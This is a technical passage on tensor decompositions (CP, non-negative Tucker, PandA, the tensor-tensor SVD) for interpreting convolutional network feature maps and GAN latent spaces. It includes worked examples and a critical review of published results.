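The two-term CP decomposition of the 2 × 2 example is unique because its terms differ in all three modes. Each mode has two independent patterns, so its k-rank is 2, and the condition is met because 2 + 2 + 2 = 2 × 2 + 2. If we moved the 2 from the bottom left to the top left, both terms would have the same row pattern, the row k-rank would fall to 1, and the condition would fail. The example would then reduce to a matrix of channels by columns, which has many two-term factorisations.

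On the 7 × 7 grid of ResNet-50's last layer, the row and column k-ranks can be at most 7. If both reach 7 and the R channel patterns are independent, the condition becomes R + 14 ≥ 2R + 2, which guarantees uniqueness for up to 12 terms. Kolda and Bader also cite a weaker condition by De Lathauwer that covers up to 30 terms for almost all tensors of this shape. Either number might be enough for a saliency map, but a diagonal object needs several terms, and the decomposition doesn't show which terms belong to the same object.

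Finding the smallest number of terms, R, that reproduces a given tensor exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. In practice, people try several values of R.

There may also be no best approximation. Consider two channels on a 2 × 2 grid:

```
   channel 1       channel 2
   0   1           1   0
   1   0           0   0
```

An exact CP decomposition needs three terms. One two-term approximation is α times the product of the pattern (1, 1/α) in all three modes, minus α times the product of (1, 0) in all three. Its squared error is 3/α² + 1/α⁴, about 0.03 for α = 10 and 0.0003 for α = 100. The error approaches zero as α grows, but no two-term approximation reaches zero, so there is always a better one.

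Meanwhile, the terms become useless as explanations. At α = 100, each has an energy of about 10,000, although the tensor's energy is 3. Their channel patterns, (1, 0.01) and (1, 0), are nearly identical, and the terms almost cancel each other. A heat map of either term would show a huge response at the top left of channel 1, where the tensor is zero.

### Non-negative Tucker

Requiring every pattern and every strength to be non-negative prevents this cancellation. The terms then cannot grow without limit while their sum stays close to the data, so a best approximation exists. Non-negative Tucker applies the same constraint to the three factors and the core, and suits features that have passed through a ReLU. Each core entry is then an amount of one channel pattern in one region of the grid, and the model only adds these amounts, as non-negative matrix factorisation does.

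A common algorithm starts from positive numbers and improves one factor at a time, then the core:

1. Hold everything else fixed. For each entry of the factor, find the part of the grid and the channels that it influences.
2. Measure how strongly the data respond there, and how strongly the current reconstruction does.
3. Multiply the entry by the first number divided by the second.

The entry grows if the reconstruction is too weak, because the ratio is then above 1, and shrinks if the reconstruction is too strong. The updates never make a positive entry negative or increase the squared error. But an entry that reaches zero stays there, and the result depends on the starting values.

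Non-negativity rules out most rotations, since mixing non-negative patterns usually produces some negative numbers, but it does not guarantee uniqueness. The first 2 × 2 example has at least two exact non-negative versions. One uses the column patterns (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) and has the simpler core, with entries of 5 and 2. The other uses simpler patterns, the left column and the right column, but its core has entries of 3, 4 and 2.

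### Many images at once

Each decomposition so far describes a single image. Running N images through the network gives an N × C × H × W array, with images as a fourth mode. An alternative to decomposing this array directly is to put the images' channel unfoldings side by side in a matrix with C rows and NHW columns, and compute its SVD.

At full size, Tucker again gives the same channel factor as the SVD of this stacked matrix. HOOI multiplies the stacked matrix by the Kronecker product of the image, row and column factors. All three are square and orthogonal, so their product is too, and the argument for one image still applies. The stacked SVD already provides channel directions that mean the same thing in every image. One can compute them without holding the full matrix in memory by summing the 2,048 × 2,048 matrices AAᵀ over the images.

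The new part is the image factor, in which each column is a pattern over the images, such as a contrast between two groups. Taken alone, this factor also comes from the SVD of a matrix, with one row per image and CHW columns. Only the core connects these patterns to channel directions and spatial positions.

A small case with two images, two channels and two positions shows what such a connection looks like. The dog is on the left in image 1 and on the right in image 2:

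```
                 image 1           image 2
               left   right      left   right
dog channel      3      1          1      3
cat channel      1      3          3      1
```

In every mode, the singular vectors are the sum (0.71, 0.71) and the difference (0.71, −0.71). Only two of the eight core entries are non-zero. The entry for the three sums is 5.66 and represents the average response. The entry for the three differences (image 1 minus image 2, dog minus cat, and left minus right) is 2.83 and represents the animals swapping sides between the images. The entry that combines the sum over images with "dog minus cat" and "left minus right" is zero because neither animal has a usual side.

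The stacked SVD finds the same two channel directions, and its "dog minus cat" map has values of 1.41 and −1.41 in image 1 and −1.41 and 1.41 in image 2. The swap is visible in these values too, but someone has to notice it, which would be hard with a thousand images. A single entry of the Tucker core could summarise the swap.

This works well only if a position means the same thing in every image. In aligned portraits, a row pattern can stand for the height of the eyes. In ordinary photographs, an object can appear anywhere, so the image factor would represent a dog and its shifted copy differently.

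### Style and geometry in image generators

The clearest application is in generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to turn a list of random numbers, the latent code, into a picture that a second network can't distinguish from a real one. A researcher can change the feature maps of a convolutional generator and see how the picture changes.

Oldfield, Georgopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Tensor Component Analysis for Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs*, decomposed the feature maps after the first convolutional block of ProgGAN and StyleGAN, which generate faces and other images. They first subtracted the average feature map tensor, entry by entry, which removes whatever all the images have in common at a given position. EigenCAM software instead subtracts one mean per channel. They then computed full-size channel, row and column bases from many generated images,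 each from the SVD of one unfolding summed over the images.

They tested each channel direction by adding it to the feature maps at every position, and each row or column direction by adding it across all channels. A regression model converted the change in the feature maps into a change in the latent code, and the generator made a new image from the edited code. Channel directions tended to change style, such as hair or skin colour, while row and column directions changed geometry, such as the angle of the head.

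To measure how their method compared with three earlier ones, Oldfield and colleagues picked three directions by hand, for hair colour, yaw (turning the head sideways) and pitch (nodding). They generated 100 random faces and three edited versions of each, and had Microsoft's face analysis service estimate all three attributes on the 400 pictures. To keep the comparison fair, they adjusted the size of the edits so that every method changed the target attribute by about the same amount. Ideally, an edit leaves the other two attributes alone, and their method changed these notably less than the earlier methods did.

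This is encouraging, but three hand-picked directions can't show how often the channel basis captures style and the spatial bases capture geometry. The paper is also inconsistent about the spatial bases. The main text places pitch in the horizontal basis and yaw in the vertical one, but the appendix takes pitch from the height basis and yaw from the width basis. The appendix is more plausible, since nodding moves a face's features up and down.

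The result is also little evidence against EigenCAM's kind of flattening. GANSpace, the main competing method, turns each image's entire feature map tensor into one long vector, so every direction mixes channels and positions, whereas a channel unfolding keeps them separate. With the same centring, the stacked matrix would give the same channel directions, including the one for hair colour.

Of the experiments by Oldfield and colleagues, multilinear mixing depends most on the tensor. They switched on one combination of a channel direction, a row pattern and a column pattern, which is equivalent to changing a single core entry. Some combinations changed the size of the forehead or the shape of the face, edits that the earlier methods did not offer. The evidence consists of example pictures, and it is hard to tell how typical they are. Still, changing a core entry and looking at the output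 seems a much better way to learn what the entry means than inspecting the direction and two patterns it combines.

### Parts and appearances

A year later, Oldfield, Tzelepis and colleagues (2022), in *PandA*, gave up separate row and column patterns. The name stands for parts and appearances, and the paper appeared at ICLR in 2023. The model treats the data as an array of images × channels × positions and writes the channel unfolding of image i as

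Zᵢ ≈ A Λᵢ Pᵀ

Each column of A is an appearance, a list of channel weights, and each column of P is a part, a non-negative map over the whole grid. All images share A and P, but each image i has its own small matrix Λᵢ. The entry in row j and column k of Λᵢ gives the amount of appearance j in part k, for example skin texture around the nose. This is a Tucker decomposition that leaves the image mode uncompressed.

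The fitting procedure alternates between updating P and A, moving each a little in the direction that reduces the squared reconstruction error. After each update to P, it sets any negative entries in P to zero. Reducing the error tends to make the parts in P perpendicular. Two non-negative maps can only be perpendicular if they never overlap, so the parts become separate regions. If the model uses only a few parts, one may cover the whole face, whereas using more gives parts for the eyebrows and teeth.

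Oldfield and colleagues compared this model with simpler ones. With separate row and column factors, each part had to be the product of a row profile and a column profile, and the parts did not match meaningful regions. Flattening the rows and columns into one dimension but allowing negative values gave parts that spread over the whole image. Only the non-negative version on the flattened grid found local regions such as eyes and mouths. The comparison is visual, without scores, but it contradicts the view that flattening the grid destroys the spatial structure an explanation needs.

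The appearances are less well determined than the parts, which non-negativity fixes. The reconstruction error depends on A only through AAᵀ, so rotating the appearances leaves it unchanged, and no other constraint fixes them. They come out in a useful order because the algorithm starts from the first singular vectors of the stacked channel matrix, and rotating those starting vectors would rotate the final ones in the same way. Consistent with this, Oldfield and colleagues found that the decomposition still worked from a random start, but the first few appearances no longer matched the most common textures.

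They compute the saliency map for appearance k as aₖᵀZᵢ, a weighted sum of channels. Before any fitting, the first map is the many-image version of uncentred EigenCAM. They found an appearance for "background" in all five generators they studied, and turned its maps into masks by marking positions with values above the average over all images. They compared these masks with those from an earlier unsupervised method by Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues, using 1,000 images per dataset from the generator StyleGAN2. The table gives the mean intersection over union.

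| Generated images | PandA | Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Cats | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Faces | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Portraits in art | 0.52 | 0.28 |

The reference masks came from another neural network, U²-Net, because no human had outlined the generated pictures. Oldfield and colleagues describe these masks as imperfect but often remarkably accurate. The scores show that one channel weight vector, learned from many images without labels, can separate foreground from background reasonably well. The comparison did not include the stacked SVD, so it doesn't show whether a tensor model is better at this.

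The parts were also useful for editing. Over 10,000 faces per edit, the ratio of total change outside the target region to total change inside it was 1.04 for eyes and 1.17 for noses, compared with 1.26 and 1.70 for the best earlier method. A ratio near 1 still means about as much total change outside the region as inside, although the outside is much larger. Training took less than a minute, compared with three to six hours for three of the competing methods.

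Sharing parts across images assumes that the images are aligned, as with faces. For unaligned images, an optional step adjusts P to each image, which takes 127 milliseconds for 100 iterations on one layer.

### The tensor-tensor SVD

One tensor method has been proven to approximate data at least as well as a matrix SVD. In *Tensor-tensor algebra for optimal representation and compression of multiway data*, Kilmer, Horesh and colleagues (2021) define a way of multiplying tensors that gives them an SVD, which can be truncated to get a best approximation. The preprint, *Tensor-Tensor Products for Optimal Representation and Compression* (2019), aims to show that high-dimensional data compress better as tensors than as matrices.

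For a feature map tensor, one version works like this:

1. Cut the tensor into H slices, one for each row of the grid. Each slice is a C × W matrix.
2. Mix the slices with an H × H orthogonal matrix M, for instance one that turns the rows into waves of different frequencies.
3. Compute the SVD of each mixed slice separately and keep its first k terms.
4. Undo the mixing.

The tensor method's squared error is never larger than that of the first k terms of the SVD of the channel unfolding. Applying the same mixing to the matrix approximation changes neither its error nor its rank, so each slice of the result has rank at most k. The tensor method uses the best approximation of that rank for each slice, so its error is no larger on any slice or in total. The same argument applies to any Tucker approximation that keeps at most k channel directions or k column patterns.

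In the first 2 × 2 example, with no mixing and k = 1, the top slice contains only channel 1's responses, 3 and 4, and the bottom slice contains only channel 2's response, 2. Both slices have rank 1, so the tensor method has no error, while a one-term matrix SVD has a squared error of 4.

This doesn't contradict the Eckart–Young theorem, because "one term" means different things in the two methods. The matrix SVD uses one channel vector for the whole grid, while the tensor method uses one per slice, here (1, 0) for the top row and (0, 1) for the bottom. On a 7 × 7 grid it would use seven. With no mixing, the tensor method in effect runs a separate uncentred EigenCAM on each row, so the resulting picture could be bright in two rows for unrelated reasons.

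The extra vectors also require more storage. For ResNet-50's last layer, one term per slice takes 7 × (2,048 + 7) = 14,385 numbers, while one matrix term takes 2,097. The tensor approximation has rank at most seven when unfolded along the channels, so seven matrix terms fit at least as well and take 14,679 numbers, only 2% more. In early layers, the tensor approximation can make better use of storage. For a 256 × 56 × 56 output, one term per slice takes 17,472 numbers and allows up to 56 channel vectors. The same storage holds only five matrix terms.

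Choosing a different mode, such as slicing by columns instead of rows, also changes the approximation. If M separates slow changes down the grid from fast ones, the result depends on which rows are next to each other, a property the Tucker Saliency Map was supposed to have. Shuffling the rows can therefore change the channel vectors and the error, which never happens with CP or Tucker, truncated or not.

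### Recent work on other objects

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists PCA, the SVD and non-negative matrix factorisation as common ways to decompose activations, but adds that they are no longer the main methods for language models. In much recent interpretability work, researchers apply tensor decompositions to something other than the feature maps of a trained convolutional network.

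*Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, finds that tensors help here by describing what a model computes rather than by making it more efficient. One of its examples, TensorLens, writes an entire transformer as a single tensor that depends on the input, whereas another, PolySAE, works on activations. An ordinary sparse autoencoder rebuilds activations as a sum of learned patterns, so it can't distinguish a compound concept from its components appearing together. PolySAE adds products of patterns. This might also help with image features, since a snout and fur at the same position mean more than the two separately.

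Other methods build the tensor structure into the network. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (2025) trains a three-layer model on photographs of digits and reads the learned patterns from its weights. The model reaches about 85% accuracy, and removing about 70% of its internal dimensions does not lower that accuracy. *A Tensor Neural Network for Interpretable and Predictive Representations* (2026) learns tensor features as part of the model, which then shows the active regions of its input without a separate heat map method. Neither approach explains an already trained ResNet. *Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability* (2025) argues that networks built from tensor factors offer additional internal features to study, but reports that these features are not inherently more selective for particular classes than those of an ordinary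 dense layer.
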